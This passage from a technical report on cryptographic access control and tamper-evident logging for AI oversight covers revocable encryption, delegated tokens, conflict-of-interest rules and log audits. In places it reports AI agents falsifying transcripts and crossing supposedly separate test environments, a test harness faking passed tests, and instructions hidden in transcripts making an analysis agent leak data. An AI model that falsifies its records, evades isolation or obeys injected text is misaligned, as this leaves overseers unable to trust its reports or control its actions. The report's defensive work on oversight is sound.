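They suggest two less demanding arrangements, both of which rely again on a trusted component to check access. An organisation could run its own server to decrypt files for authorised readers, or it could run the checks inside protected hardware at the cloud company. *IBBE-SGX* (2018) uses such hardware to control access for groups.

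### Two recent revocable schemes

The scheme by Li and colleagues revokes readers by adding a condition to the stored record. Suppose R2's policy admits evaluators with clearance for user data. To shut out Ben, the developer chooses an extra condition, such as "active in September", and sends the storage server a short instruction. The server then produces a record with this policy:

`(the old policy) AND active in September`

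Chloe can still read R2 if her key has the new attribute. Opening a record takes three pairings, however long the policy is. Li and colleagues report that revocation is at least 89 percent faster than in the best earlier scheme with similar protection. Each record also carries a checksum, a short value computed from its contents, which the server must leave unchanged. If the server damages the record during an update, Chloe's software will detect the damage.

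However, the scheme assumes that the server never gives a revoked reader the original record. It also leaves revocation to the data's owner, who in AI oversight is usually the developer.

Chiu's design divides time into epochs, fixed periods such as weeks. Every record's policy requires an attribute for the current epoch, and the authority gives the next epoch's attribute only to readers whose access it hasn't revoked. At the start of each epoch, the owner re-encrypts each record's symmetric key under the new policy and publishes the result on a ledger.

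Chiu measured the computing time for 200 records over three minutes. With about 30 revocations in that time, changing the encrypted keys after each one took 1,292 seconds of computing, while changing them once a minute took 129. The ratio depends on how often revocations occur. A developer that revokes five overseers' access a year but changes the keys every week would do about ten times as much work as one that changes them only after a revocation.

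In a further test, a contractor called Carl could open all 30 records before his revocation and none of the 30 newly encrypted keys afterwards. But the ledger keeps the old encrypted keys so that auditors can see the history, and the records' symmetric keys stay the same. Carl could still use his old ABE key to open an old ledger entry, then use the symmetric key inside to open the record. The result is consistent with Chiu's claim, which is only that a revoked reader can't open new entries, but this form of revocation offers little protection for stored records.

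Carl's case shows that two things oversight needs can conflict. An append-only ledger stops a developer from secretly deleting evidence, but revocation works only if someone deletes the old encrypted keys. One solution is to put only hashes on the ledger and keep the encrypted keys somewhere they can be erased.

A key server removes the need for epochs. In Chiu's comparison, a reader got a record's key in 1.26 milliseconds from a server and in 11.84 milliseconds through attribute-based encryption (ABE).

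### When the developer revokes the overseer

A developer could also end Ben's access because he is about to find something. He would lose all future records and any stored ones he hadn't yet opened. He would keep his notes and any copies he had made, so an export ban, which stops him from making copies, would leave him much more exposed to a sudden cut-off.

Frequent renewal makes such a cut-off easy. If Ben's token lasts five minutes or his key needs a weekly update, the developer can just stop renewing it and blame a technical fault. A long-lived ABE key protects him better, because the developer would have to change or withhold stored records to shut him out of them, and anyone with hashes of the encrypted log could detect a change.

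Ciphertext delegation needs no secret key, which creates a different risk. Whoever stores the log could remove the incident tag from R5 and refresh the random number, and the record Dev received would look as if it had never had the tag. The log writer can guard against this by signing the ordinary labels and a commitment to the contents when it creates the record. The signature should leave out the time labels so that it stays valid when the server legitimately removes them.

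#### Notice periods

An agreement could require the developer to give notice, such as two weeks, before ending access. That would give Ben time to read the most important records and to object publicly if he thought the decision unfair. But a developer that runs the server could ignore the notice period and end his access immediately with one deletion.

The authority can make the promise enforceable by issuing credentials in advance. If Ben always holds key updates for the next two weeks, the developer needs at least two weeks to lock him out of new records, as long as the records still reach him. For an investigation as short as the six days METR's team spent at OpenAI, a single one-week credential would be enough. But a thief who steals Ben's key also gets those two weeks of access.

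#### Joint consent

The developer and an independent body could instead control access jointly, but this has the weakness already described for two key holders. If either can revoke access alone, either can cut Ben off, and if both must agree, either can block the revocation and leave him with access he should no longer have.

Splitting control among three organisations, any two of which can release a key, avoids both problems. Even if the developer were one of the three, Ben would lose his access only if a second organisation also refused.

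*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system with a similar division of control over AI logs. The company running a model publishes each request and answer in encrypted form. Several parties hold shares of the decryption key, and a fixed minimum number must cooperate to use it. For a set period after publication, anyone can demand a check. Protected hardware then decrypts the entry, runs the model again and compares the answers.

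The company that ran the model can't cancel this check on its own. But the design assumes that the checkers behind at least two thirds of the money staked on the system are honest, and the paper comes from the company that built the system. Only approved software inside the hardware can read the records, so Ben could not use EigenAI to read a transcript and follow up on something unexpected. The fixed period would be worth copying in an agreement with human investigators.

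#### Revocation by a third party

A third option is to let only a neutral body, such as an arbitrator, end access. The developer would have to give a reason, and Ben could answer it. This is the strongest protection against a developer that wants to stop an investigation, but it could be too slow if someone steals Ben's password on a weekend. OpenAI's dispute procedure for embedded assessors isn't independent in this way, because only the company and its foundation handle disputes.

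The developer could instead have a limited emergency power to suspend Ben's access at once for up to 48 hours. It would have to tell him and the arbitrator why, and preserve all the records he was entitled to read. His access would return automatically unless the arbitrator extended the suspension, and the time he lost would be added to the end of his access period. The developer shouldn't be able to suspend him again for the same reason. Someone other than the developer has to control the keys or the server, so that the developer can't block the automatic return.

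Dev's access rests on a legal right, so the developer should have no power to end it. If the developer suspects someone has stolen Dev's key, it can ask the regulator to replace the key. A developer will probably insist on being able to withdraw access from invited evaluators, so a notice period with an emergency suspension is a more realistic demand than a veto over withdrawal.

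## When readers, teams and labels change

During an investigation, people join, the questions get broader, and someone finds a wrong label. How much work each change takes depends on where the access policy is stored.

### A new reader

Suppose Chloe joins in week 31 and is allowed to read the 1,300 reasoning transcripts from week 29. If every record has its own access control list, someone has to add her to 1,300 lists. With roles, an administrator adds her to one role that already covers those transcripts. With key-policy encryption (KP-ABE), she needs one new key containing her policy. With ciphertext-policy encryption (CP-ABE), she also needs one new key, provided the policies on the transcripts already admit readers with her attributes. If those policies admit only the safety team and she isn't on it, someone who can read the transcripts has to encrypt them again.

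With access lists, Chloe can read transcripts from before she joined only if someone adds her to each old record. A KP-ABE key opens any record whose labels match it, regardless of when she got the key. *Attribute-Based Encryption for Fine-Grained Access Control of Encrypted Data*, by Goyal, Pandey and colleagues, compares this with a television broadcaster that could stop keeping track of what each subscriber may watch once it has made their keys. Access to old records suits incident investigators, who nearly always arrive after the event. The developer might not want a new employee to read old records, and would then have to limit her key to the weeks after she joined.

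### A wider task

Ben now has clearance for user data and needs the reasoning transcripts from week 28 as well as the tool calls. With access lists, someone again has to edit the list for every transcript, whereas with roles, Ben only needs a second role. Adding the transcripts to his existing role would be just as quick, but it would also give everyone else on the tool-call team access to them.

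In KP-ABE, the authority issues Ben an extra key for "reasoning transcript AND week 28". Goyal and colleagues show that a user can combine several keys into one with an OR at the top, so Ben doesn't have to keep track of which key decrypts which records. In CP-ABE, he needs a new key with the attributes for his new assignment, kept separate from the old key so that attributes from the two assignments aren't combined.

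Some extensions of access require more than a new key. Transluce's planned second assessment at OpenAI, as thezvi quotes the terms, would add information on how evaluation results affect decisions to release a model. Much of that information is probably in minutes and messages that logging software never labelled or encrypted, so someone would have to collect and label them before any policy could cover them.

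### A corrected label

Ana discovers that R4, a reasoning transcript from week 29, contains a user's medical details. Chloe has no clearance for user data, so she should lose access to R4. On a server that checks labels, Ana changes one label on R4, and Chloe's next request for it fails. On a server that uses an access list, Ana deletes one name, Chloe's, from R4's list.

In KP-ABE, adding the label "user data" to R4 has no effect on Chloe, because extra labels never close a record. R4 has to lose a label that her policy requires. If her policy requires "checked, no user data", a storage server can strip that label and refresh the random number, as it does for revocation. But if her policy is only "reasoning transcript AND week 29", R4 needs a new type label, such as "transcript with user data". The value for that label depends on the random number s, which the log writer has thrown away.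 In the 2006 construction, the key authority could still calculate it, because it knows the secret behind each label:

`(T_old^s)^(t_new / t_old) = T_new^s`

Anyone else would have to decrypt R4 and encrypt it again.

In CP-ABE, R4's policy needs the extra condition "cleared for user data". Some revocable schemes let a storage server add a condition without reading the record. In a basic scheme, someone has to decrypt R4 and re-encrypt it under the new policy. Making a policy less strict always requires decrypting and re-encrypting the record, because a server that could loosen policies on its own could give anyone access. As with revocation, Chloe's key still opens any surviving old copy of R4.

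| Change | Access list | Role | KP-ABE | CP-ABE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chloe joins | Add her to each record's list, old records included | Add her to one role; old records open at once | Issue one key; old records open if their labels match | Issue one key; old records open if their policies admit her |
| Ben's task widens | Add him to each further record's list | Add him to a second role | Issue an extra key | Issue a new key, and re-encrypt if no existing policy fits |
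| R4 contains user data | Take Chloe off one list | Remove R4 from her role's permissions | Re-encrypt R4 with other labels | Re-encrypt R4 with a stricter policy |

A developer could also use relabelling to withdraw evidence. For example, it could announce that R4 contains user data the day after Chloe asks about it. A correction should therefore leave the old label visible and show the date, the reason and who made the change. A colleague of Chloe's with clearance could then check whether the reason is true.

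### Passing on part of an access right

Ben may want to give a colleague or an AI agent only some of his access. With KP-ABE he can make a narrower key himself, without asking the authority. This works in the second of the two main constructions by Goyal and colleagues, which accepts any text as a label. Each part of a key there hides its share like this, with g2 and the function T public and r random:

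`g2^(share) · T(label)^r and g^r`

Ben can multiply a hidden share by a number, or add a number to it, without learning the share. That is all he needs to add a condition. Take his policy "tool call AND week 28" from the earlier example, with the secret 7, the shares 10 and 2, and arithmetic modulo 11. Suppose each record also has a label for the test environment it came from, and an agent should read only environment 417:

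1. Ben multiplies his shares by 8 and 4, which gives 3 and 8.
2. He gives the new condition "environment 417" the share 0. The three shares still lead to the secret, because 3 · 3 − 3 · 8 + 0 = −15, which is 7 modulo 11.
3. He draws a random curve that is 0 at x = 0, such as x + 2x², and adds its values 3, 10 and 10. The shares become 6, 7 and 10, and 3 · 6 − 3 · 7 + 10 is again 7.

Without step 3, the agent could divide out the 8 and the 4 and recover Ben's own key. Ben can also narrow a policy that contains an OR by deleting the key parts for one branch.

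The derived key can test only the labels that the log writer put on the records, so it can't be set to stop working at a certain time, such as six o'clock, or after a certain number of records, such as 500.

Macaroons, a type of access token that Google researchers introduced in 2014, can carry limits like these. They use a keyed hash, which nobody can compute without a secret key. The server makes Ben's token from its own secret, and he adds restrictions by hashing again:

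`tag 0 = H(server's secret, "Ben: tool calls, week 28")`
`tag 1 = H(tag 0, "environment 417 only")`
`tag 2 = H(tag 1, "at most 500 records")`
`tag 3 = H(tag 2, "until 18:00 today")`

Ben gives the agent the four pieces of text and tag 3. The agent can add a further restriction for a helper, but it can't remove the time limit, because it would need tag 2 and nobody can reverse the hash to get that from tag 3. When the agent requests a record, the server recomputes the tags from its secret and checks each restriction. As Surapani and colleagues point out, whoever verifies the restrictions has to be able to interpret them. A server should refuse a token that contains a restriction it doesn't recognise, and to enforce "at most 500 records" it has to keep a count.

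A macaroon can also require fresh confirmation from another service. For example, METR could confirm at each session that Ben's investigation is still open. But the log server's operator holds the secret key used to create the tokens, so macaroons don't restrain a developer that runs the server.

### AI agents as readers

An AI analysis agent can read an AI developer's records only by exercising Ben's right to read them, which depends on his employer's agreement with the developer. Surapani and colleagues describe this delegation in layers, with the person at the top, then the organisation running the agent, the main agent, any helper agents, and finally the tools and servers they use. Each layer should receive no more authority than the one above it. In practice, a helper can end up with more, because it may receive a vague description of its task and a credential that identifies the software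 but not the person behind it. In a review of 89 sources, they found few documented deployments in which every important action was traceable to a person, stayed within what that person had delegated, and could be contested later.

People also give agents goals instead of lists of records. If Ben types "find out why they built the message board", the agent decides which records to read. Surapani and colleagues recommend an explicit "authorization envelope" for each task, which fixes the operations, objects, recipients, time and depth of delegation. Ben's agent could be allowed to read tool calls from environment 417 until 18:00, report only to Ben, and use helpers that can't create further helpers.

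A shared agent can reveal records to someone who isn't allowed to read them. Suppose Ben and Chloe's employer runs one agent with a credential that covers both their assignments. Ben asks it to summarise R4. He may not read R4, but the agent can open it because Chloe may. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its legitimate access for someone who lacks that access. To prevent it, the agent should use Ben's token for Ben's requests and Chloe's for hers.

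A transcript may contain text that an AI analysis agent treats as an instruction. If the agent can also send messages, it might then leak what it reads, so it should have no tool for contacting the outside world. Narrow access also limits the damage from ordinary mistakes, which analysis agents often made in the Hugging Face investigation.

The agreement should also specify which company's model analyses the records. METR's team mostly used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse OpenAI's records. If the team had used a model hosted by Anthropic, every transcript it analysed would have passed through a competitor's servers.

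### Who certifies a reader's attributes

In the schemes described so far, a single key authority has to know all of a reader's attributes. But Ben's employer knows whether he still works there, a regulator might know whether he is accredited, and the developer knows whether it has approved him to see user data. In multi-authority ABE, each organisation issues key parts for the attributes it can vouch for. R2 could then have the policy "employer: investigator AND developer: cleared for user data".

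Separate authorities could let readers pool their key parts again. Lu, Waters and Wu, in *Multi-Authority Registered Attribute-Based Encryption*, describe the usual remedy, in which every authority builds a hash of the reader's identifier into the key. In the scheme that Lewko and Waters published in 2011, the log writer splits two numbers among the conditions, the random number s and the number 0. For each condition Ben meets, his software obtains:

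`e(g, g)^(share of s) · e(H(Ben), g)^(share of 0)`

Suppose the shares of 0 are 4 and 8, again modulo 11, and H(Ben) hides the number 5. When Ben combines his two results, the unwanted part has the exponent 2 · (5 · 4) − 5 · 8 = 0 and disappears. If the second key part belongs to Chloe instead, and H(Chloe) hides the number 3, the exponent is 2 · (5 · 4) − 3 · 8 = 16, or 5 modulo 11, so the unwanted part remains and the record stays encrypted.

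The authorities don't have to communicate with each other, but they must all use the same identifier for Ben and check that the applicant is Ben. Each authority can also refuse to issue its own attribute, so the policy for an inspector such as Dev shouldn't require an attribute from the developer.

Marcelletti and colleagues, in *Balancing Confidentiality and Transparency for Blockchain-based Process-Aware Information Systems*, report a prototype called CONFETTY with a similar mix of certifiers. Its example is a hospital, where the health ministry can vouch for staff, a public registry for patients and an insurance registrar for insurers. An inspector from the ministry takes no part in treatment but can read the records afterwards. With four authorities, these steps took on average:

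| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Requesting a key, once and after every change of attributes | 2,695 ms |
| Encrypting a message | 247 ms |
| Fetching and decrypting a message | 169 ms |

At these speeds, encrypting the 70,000 agent messages from the Hugging Face investigation one at a time would take almost five hours, and reading them would take more than three. These times exclude human steps and blockchain delays.

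CONFETTY divides trust among four authorities, but the division is weaker than it appears because users ask the platform for their keys, and the threat model treats the platform as trusted. The inspector also gets access only if whoever sets up the process chooses to add that role to the policies. In AI oversight, the developer would probably set up the process, so the clause giving the inspector access would again have to be compulsory.

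### Readers who make their own keys

In multi-authority ABE, each authority still holds a long-term secret that can generate keys for its attributes. Registered ABE removes these secrets. Readers generate their own private keys and send only the matching public keys to a key curator, who assigns attributes and combines all the public keys into one short key for the log writers. The curator's calculation is deterministic and uses no secrets, so anyone can repeat it to check the result.

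In the simplified version that Lu and colleagues explain, each reader has a numbered slot with its own public value. Suppose Ana and Ben have clearance for user data and Chloe and Dev don't. For the attribute "cleared", the curator multiplies the values of the readers who lack it, Chloe and Dev, and the log writer uses the product to mask records. A public table contains a correction value for every pair of different slots, and the curator combines some of these into a helper key for each reader. Ben can remove the mask with his helper key, which combines the correction values for Ben–Chloe and Ben–Dev. Chloe can't remove it because she would need a correction value for Chloe–Chloe, which the table doesn't contain.

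The table grows roughly with the square of the number of readers. It has 9,900 pairs for 100 readers and 999,000 for 1,000, so giving every analysis agent its own slot would soon become a problem. The maximum number of readers also has to be fixed at the start, and policies can't use NOT. Lu and colleagues give another construction without these limits, but it relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of hiding how a program works that is still far too slow for practical use. Their main contribution is combining registered and multi-authority ABE, so that an employer, a regulator and a developer could each run a separate curator.

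Registered ABE moves some of the trust to the initial setup. In the simplified version, the public table depends on a secret number α, and anyone who kept α could open every record. Several organisations could perform the setup together so that none of them knew α. A dishonest curator could still register an invented reader with every attribute, but the registration would be public and an auditor could question it.

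Readers who join late are a bigger problem for investigations. When Chloe registers in week 31, the combined public key changes. The developer encrypted the transcripts from week 29 under an older public key that didn't include hers, so she can't open them. Somebody would have to re-encrypt them, or an independent body would have to register spare keys for investigators in advance and hand them out when needed. That body could then read anything the spare keys open.

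### When past reading limits future reading

The new investigator may already have read a competitor's records. Consultancies have long faced this problem, and David Brewer and Michael Nash turned their usual rule into a formal model in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989). The model sorts records by company and puts competing companies into the same conflict class. Someone who has read nothing yet may choose any company. After that:

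`Ben may read a record if, for every record he has already read,`
`both records belong to the same company`
`OR the two companies are in different conflict classes`

Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic are in one class and Hugging Face is in another. At first, Ben may read records from any of them. Once he has read an OpenAI record, he can still read records from OpenAI and Hugging Face, but not from Anthropic.

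Brewer and Nash also restrict writing. Without such a rule, Ben could put what he learned at OpenAI into a Hugging Face file, and Chloe, who works on Anthropic and Hugging Face, could read it there. The same could happen if Ben and Chloe share an analysis agent that remembers earlier sessions, so each developer's records should have a separate agent memory.

A similar rule came up in the 2026 negotiations over embedded evaluators. One of Reuters' sources said the measures under discussion included preventing evaluators embedded at one AI company from working at another at the same time. This rule would be looser than the Chinese Wall, because it would end when the assignment did. Ben could leave OpenAI on Friday and start at Anthropic on Monday without breaking it, even though he would still remember what he had learned at OpenAI. A cooling-off period would close part of this gap by restricting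 an evaluator's access for some months based on what they had already read.

ABE can't enforce either rule with fixed keys and fixed record policies. Whether a record opens depends only on the key and the record, so a key that opens an Anthropic record on Monday will still open it after Ben reads OpenAI's on Tuesday. A key for OpenAI alone would avoid the conflict, but someone else would have made the choice for him. An Anthropic record could carry the policy "NOT embedded at OpenAI", but someone would then have to replace Ben's key when he starts at OpenAI and stop the old one from working.

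Some system therefore has to record what Ben has read. A server can store this history and check it at each request. A key authority can enforce a rougher version of the rule by treating each key it issues as if Ben had already used it. But OpenAI and Anthropic each control their own records, and neither can see what Ben reads at the other. They would need a shared register, preferably kept by a neutral body, that lists each evaluator, the developer and the dates. It wouldn't need to contain anything about the records.

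The rule would also reduce the supply of evaluators. Covering five competing developers in a class would take at least five separate people or teams. METR had agreements with both OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. If the ban applied to organisations, METR would have to drop one of them. If it applied to individuals, METR could keep two teams, but they couldn't discuss whether both companies' models fail in the same way. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the open letter from September, calls for several evaluation organisations at each developer, which would be harder to arrange under a ban on organisations.

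Competing developers are only one source of conflicts of interest. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises the Forum's separate standard for independent evaluations, AEF-1, because its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. A register could include recent jobs and past consulting if it went back far enough. Evaluators would have to declare job offers themselves, because records of what they have read would not show an offer.

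## Proving who read what and that nothing is missing

People call a system "auditable" for at least three reasons. An outsider may be able to inspect the policy in force, see who read which records, or check that no records are missing. A system can have one of these properties without the others. With ciphertext-policy encryption (CP-ABE), for example, anyone who holds the encrypted R5 can see its policy, but not who has opened it or whether another alert is missing from the log.

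### Who could have read R5 in August

Suppose a trade secret from R5 appears in a newspaper in September, and the developer wants to know who could have read R5 on 3 August. The current settings don't answer that, because people have joined and left since. Each design needs different historical evidence:

| Design | Evidence that answers the question | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Access list | R5's list as it stood on 3 August | Tokens the server issued earlier that still worked |
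| Roles | Each role's members and permissions on that day | The same tokens |
| Attribute rule on a server | The rule, the readers' attributes and R5's labels on that day | The same tokens |
| Key-policy encryption (KP-ABE) | R5's labels and a register of every key issued so far, with its policy | Keys that readers copied or derived for others |
| CP-ABE | R5's policy and a register of every key issued so far, with its attributes | Copied keys, and older copies of R5 with a looser policy |

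A server that overwrites old permissions destroys the evidence of who could read what. With either form of ABE, the encrypted log alone is not enough to show who could read it, because only the key authority knows which keys it has issued. Registered ABE is an exception, since its readers' public keys and attributes are open to inspection.

Overseers also need this history. Dev, for example, may want to prove that the developer failed to give access to R5 when the law required it. If the developer granted the permission in October, it could backdate the entry to August. The developer should therefore record every change to a permission, label or key in a log that it can't rewrite without being detected.

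### Who did read it

A key server can log each key before releasing it, as Keypad did, although the log entry doesn't show whether or how often Ben then read the record. The server should also log refusals, so that Ben can later prove he asked for a record and didn't get it.

With ABE, decrypting a copied record leaves no log entry. The storage server could log Ben's download, but if he takes all 70,000 messages at once, the entry doesn't show which ones he read. This lack of a record protects an investigator who wants to keep his questions private, but not the users whose data he might be browsing.

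#### Tracing a leaked key

Accountable ABE ties each key to its holder, so that someone who finds a leaked copy can tell whose it was. Yu, Ren and colleagues wrote *Defending Against Key Abuse Attacks in KP-ABE Enabled Broadcast Systems* with television subscribers in mind, who might email their keys to friends. They write that it would be ideal to prevent people from using each other's keys, but that this might require online servers to monitor key use. Such servers would remove ABE's main advantage, so Yu and colleagues settled for tracing.

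The scheme gives each reader a binary number and makes each digit an extra condition in that reader's key. Eight readers need three digits, so Ben might be 011 and Chloe 110. A normal record accepts either value for every digit, so the numbers don't affect who can read it.

Suppose a website offers a program that decrypts the developer's transcripts. The authority makes a test record that accepts only 011 and feeds it to the program. If the program decrypts the record, the program contains Ben's key. Cryptographers call this black-box tracing because the authority never has to see the key.

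The scheme hides which digits a record requires, along with some of the ordinary labels, so that the program cannot detect a test. If all the labels were visible, the program could detect a test when it failed to open a record whose labels matched its key. Hiding labels is a disadvantage for Dev, who can use visible ones to find records that lack an incident tag. The security proof also covers colluding readers only if no two of them have exactly the same access rights, but colleagues on an investigation often have identical rights.

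Ziegler, Marsalek and Palfinger, in *White-Box Traceable Attribute-Based Encryption with Hidden Policies and Outsourced Decryption*, address a different risk, that the key authority leaks a key and blames a reader. Ben picks a secret number and gives the authority only a commitment to it. The authority builds his key around the commitment without learning the number. An auditor who obtains a leaked key can then extract an identity and a number from it:

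- If the identity doesn't exist, the authority made the key.
- If the identity is Ben's and the number matches his commitment, the key came from him.
- If the identity is Ben's but the number doesn't match, the authority tried to frame him.

This protection would help Ben if the developer were the key authority and wanted to discredit him. But the tracing is white-box, so the auditor needs the key itself, not just a program that uses it.

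Neither method replaces a read log. Both work only after someone finds a leaked key, and neither can show whether Ben gave the key away or a thief stole it. If Ben leaks the text of R1, or the symmetric key that opens it, there is no ABE key to trace. If he reads R1 out of curiosity and tells nobody, neither method can detect that he read it.

### Decrypting only what an audit needs

A read log can itself contain sensitive information. An entry recording that a doctor opened a patient's cancer file reveals something about the patient, and an auditor who checks the entry may need to see more. *Privacy-Preserving Audit for Broker-Based Health Information Exchange* (Oh, Chun and colleagues, 2014) presents a system that checks whether doctors had a valid reason to obtain patients' records through a network connecting hospitals, while limiting how much the auditor decrypts.

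The network logs each access, and hospitals supply registration and billing data to justify it. The hospitals or a central data processor encrypt this data in levels of sensitivity. In one example, the provider's code is the least sensitive, the type of blood test is in the middle, and the test result is the most sensitive.

The system uses hierarchical identity-based encryption, which lets the holder of a key derive keys for everything below it in a hierarchy but nothing above it. A key for the blood test's result therefore also opens the test's type and the provider's code, while a key for the provider's code opens only that code. The names used as public keys are made of readable details such as a patient's code, the hospital and the date, so an auditor can find the right entry without having to test a key on every record, which the searchable log from 2004 required.

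An algorithm called *reduce* then compares each access with a policy written in formal logic. It can return "no violation", "violation" or a residual policy, which lists the conditions it couldn't check with the data it had. Oh and colleagues illustrate this with a document about a patient that one provider sent to another. Their policy requires a medical bill within 365 days, matching insurance details, and evidence that the patient either visited the second provider or had a test there. The audit goes like this:

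1. The algorithm runs on the readable data. It finds one bill for a visit and one for a test, both within the time limit, but can't read the details. It returns the remaining conditions as a residual policy.
2. The audit software sees that it needs the insurance table and either the visits table or the tests table. The tests table contains level 3 data and the visits table only goes up to level 2, so it requests level 2 keys for the insurance and visits tables.
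3. The algorithm runs again and finds a matching visit. It reports that the access was legitimate and explains which bill, insurance entry and visit justified it.

Nobody decrypts the test results. If the visits table hadn't settled the question, the software could have requested the next level.

Oh and colleagues tested the system on an invented log of 9,644 accesses over four months. On a 2.3 GHz processor, these steps took on average:

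| Step | Data up to level 2 | Data up to level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Generating a key | 11.73 ms | 17.73 ms |
| Decrypting the data | 13.77 ms | 20.82 ms |
| Running the algorithm, both times | 41.3 ms | 42.6 ms |
| Whole audit of one access | 66.80 ms | 81.15 ms |

At 81 accesses a day, which is typical for such a network, auditing a month's accesses would take about three minutes. If Ben's AI agent read all 70,000 messages from the Hugging Face investigation, checking each read at the slower speed would take just over an hour and a half. These estimates are rough because Oh and colleagues timed only two accesses, 20 times each, and a policy for AI logs would be different.

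Such a policy might let an investigator open a transcript with user data only if a monitor had flagged it or an incident report named its test environment. An auditor could check most of Ben's reads from dates and labels, and the rest by decrypting the monitor's flag, without reading the transcripts. But the algorithm can test only rules written in formal logic. A bill can show that a doctor treated a patient, but not that she needed the file she opened. Where human judgement is necessary, the auditor may still have to read the data.

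The hospitals must also trust the data processor, because it generates the keys. As a partial check, the data processor and the audit software each log which keys the software requested. They can also record the residual policy that made a key necessary. If one side deleted an entry, comparing the two logs could reveal the gap. This would suit AI oversight well, with one log at the key server and another at Ben's organisation.

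### Hash chains and hash trees

The simplest way to detect changes to a log is a hash chain, in which each new value covers the one before:

`C_n = H(C_(n−1), entry n)`

If the developer alters entry 3 in a log of eight, C_3 and every later value change, and anyone who saved the original C_8 can detect the change. But Ben needs every later entry to check entry 3 against C_8, and he may not be allowed to read some of them. The log could chain the entries' hashes instead of their text, but he would still need every later hash.

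Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, solved this problem in 2009 with a growing version of the Merkle tree, which the developer used earlier to commit to a record's fields. The log's entries are now the leaves. With h3 for the hash of entry 3 and h(1–4) for the combined hash of entries 1 to 4, an eight-entry log has this root:

`root 8 = H(h(1–4), h(5–8))`

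An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. For entry 3, the developer sends Ben the entry and three hashes: h4, h(1–2) and h(5–8). Ben hashes the entry and computes:

`h(3–4) = H(h3, h4)`
`h(1–4) = H(h(1–2), h(3–4))`
`root 8 = H(h(1–4), h(5–8))`

If the result equals the root that the developer signed, entry 3 is in the log with exactly this text. Ben learns only the other entries' hashes, which should include salts so that he can't guess short entries.

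A consistency proof shows that a later log only adds to an earlier one. Suppose Ben saved the root when the log had six entries. The two missing places counted as "empty", a fixed marker:

`root 6 = H(h(1–4), H(h(5–6), empty))`
`root 8 = H(h(1–4), H(h(5–6), h(7–8)))`

The developer sends h(1–4), h(5–6) and h(7–8), and Ben recomputes both roots. If both match, the first six entries haven't changed. If the developer had altered entry 3 in the meantime, no value of h(1–4) would produce both roots.

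The proofs stay short as the log grows. For a random entry in a log of 80 million, Crosby and Wallach's prototype returned a proof of about 3 kilobytes, while a hash chain would have needed about 800 megabytes. The prototype added 1,750 entries a second on one processor core, so it could log the 70,000 agent messages in 40 seconds.

#### Proving that a search result is complete

Dev also needs to know that a list of incident records is complete. Crosby and Wallach mark each entry as flagged or not, and each combined hash in the tree also covers whether any entry below it is flagged. If only entries 3 and 6 are flagged as incidents, the developer sends Dev those two entries and four hashes marked "no incident": h(1–2), h4, h5 and h(7–8). Dev can recompute the root from these and see that they account for the whole log.

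The developer could have built the tree with a false flag above entry 6. An auditor who opened entry 6 would notice, because its tag would contradict the flag. But an alert that never received the tag stays hidden. Nobody can add a tag to an old entry, so if Ana links R3 to the incident in week 31, she has to write a new entry that refers to R3.

The same method lets a developer delete entries whose retention period has ended and prove that it deleted no others. The developer could then meet its duty to delete personal data without casting doubt on whether the rest of the log is complete.

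#### Somebody has to check

A developer could keep two versions of the log and show Dev the one without R5. Each version would pass every test on its own, so Dev and Ben can discover this only by comparing their roots. Crosby and Wallach therefore require whoever submits an entry to pass the signed root immediately to auditors, at least one of whom must be honest. The developer could instead publish each root somewhere public, so that everyone receives the same one. Auditors don't have to check every root, but the developer must never know which ones they will skip.

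Even a perfectly maintained tree, like any signed log, can't reveal an event that nobody logged or show that an entry was true when someone wrote it. Crosby and Wallach acknowledge that whoever submits entries can insert garbage, and the falsified transcripts from July show that agents sometimes do.

Careful reading is not a reliable way to detect altered records. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) altered one passage in each of 115 records of coding agents' work and asked three AI models and 20 people to spot the changes. One model detected 49 percent of the altered records and wrongly suspected 5 percent of the originals. Another detected 85 percent but wrongly suspected 42 percent of the originals. The people detected 37 percent by majority vote.

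### A record the agent doesn't write

Zhao explains why a better test of the same log would not help. Suppose the developer claims that Ben has received every tool call from week 28. Ben's log is the same whether R1 was the only call or the agent made a second one and left it out, so any method that uses only this log and confirms the claim when it is true would also confirm it when it is false. Confirming the claim requires a record that neither the agent nor the team running it writes, although a single authenticated outside record of a missing call can be enough to refute it.

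Zhao therefore wants a claim to specify its policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and a rule for reaching a verdict. The developer's claim might become: "The log contains every request that the agents sent to outside servers from 6 to 12 July. The hosting company's network log will settle this, and one unmatched request refutes it." If the network log has gaps and no mismatch turns up, the verdict should be "undecidable" and should name the missing record.

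Dai and colleagues tested such a second record. An agent's harness, the software that passes messages between the model and its tools, usually writes the log. They examined 16 harness frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the harness. Their own system keeps a separate ledger at two points the harness can't avoid, logging all traffic with the model as well as every process the harness starts and every file it changes.

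A program then compares the two records. It flags anything in the ledger that is missing from the harness's log as an omission, and anything in the log that is missing from the ledger as an invention or alteration. In the strictest test, for which the researchers fixed the rules before the runs began, the program detected 64 of 66 alterations. The search for inventions raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The search for omissions found real gaps in 15 of those records, because SWE-agent, a widely used harness, had dropped some of the model's tool calls without noting it.

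In a harder experiment, the harness falsified failed software tests as passed, both in its log and in what it sent to the model. The ledger of model traffic therefore contained the false results too. But the ledger of processes had recorded the failed tests' exit codes, which exposed all 11 falsifications.

The test runs lasted at most seven minutes each. The method also assumes that the harness can't bypass the ledger, which is a strong assumption for agents like those in July, which communicated across supposedly separate test environments. The ledger also doesn't detect changes to the final tool output, because that output never goes back to the model.

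Whoever runs the ledger could also rewrite it. Dai and colleagues checked their ledger against the model provider's copies of 708 calls, and all matched. But when OpenAI tests its own model, it is also the provider, so its copies are no more independent than its log. Logs from the server that received the requests would be better evidence. For the July attack, Hugging Face's server logs could show requests that were missing from OpenAI's transcripts.

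#### Grading the evidence

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose a scale for how well a record resists tampering:

| Grade | Kind of record | Tampering that nobody could detect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own account | Any |
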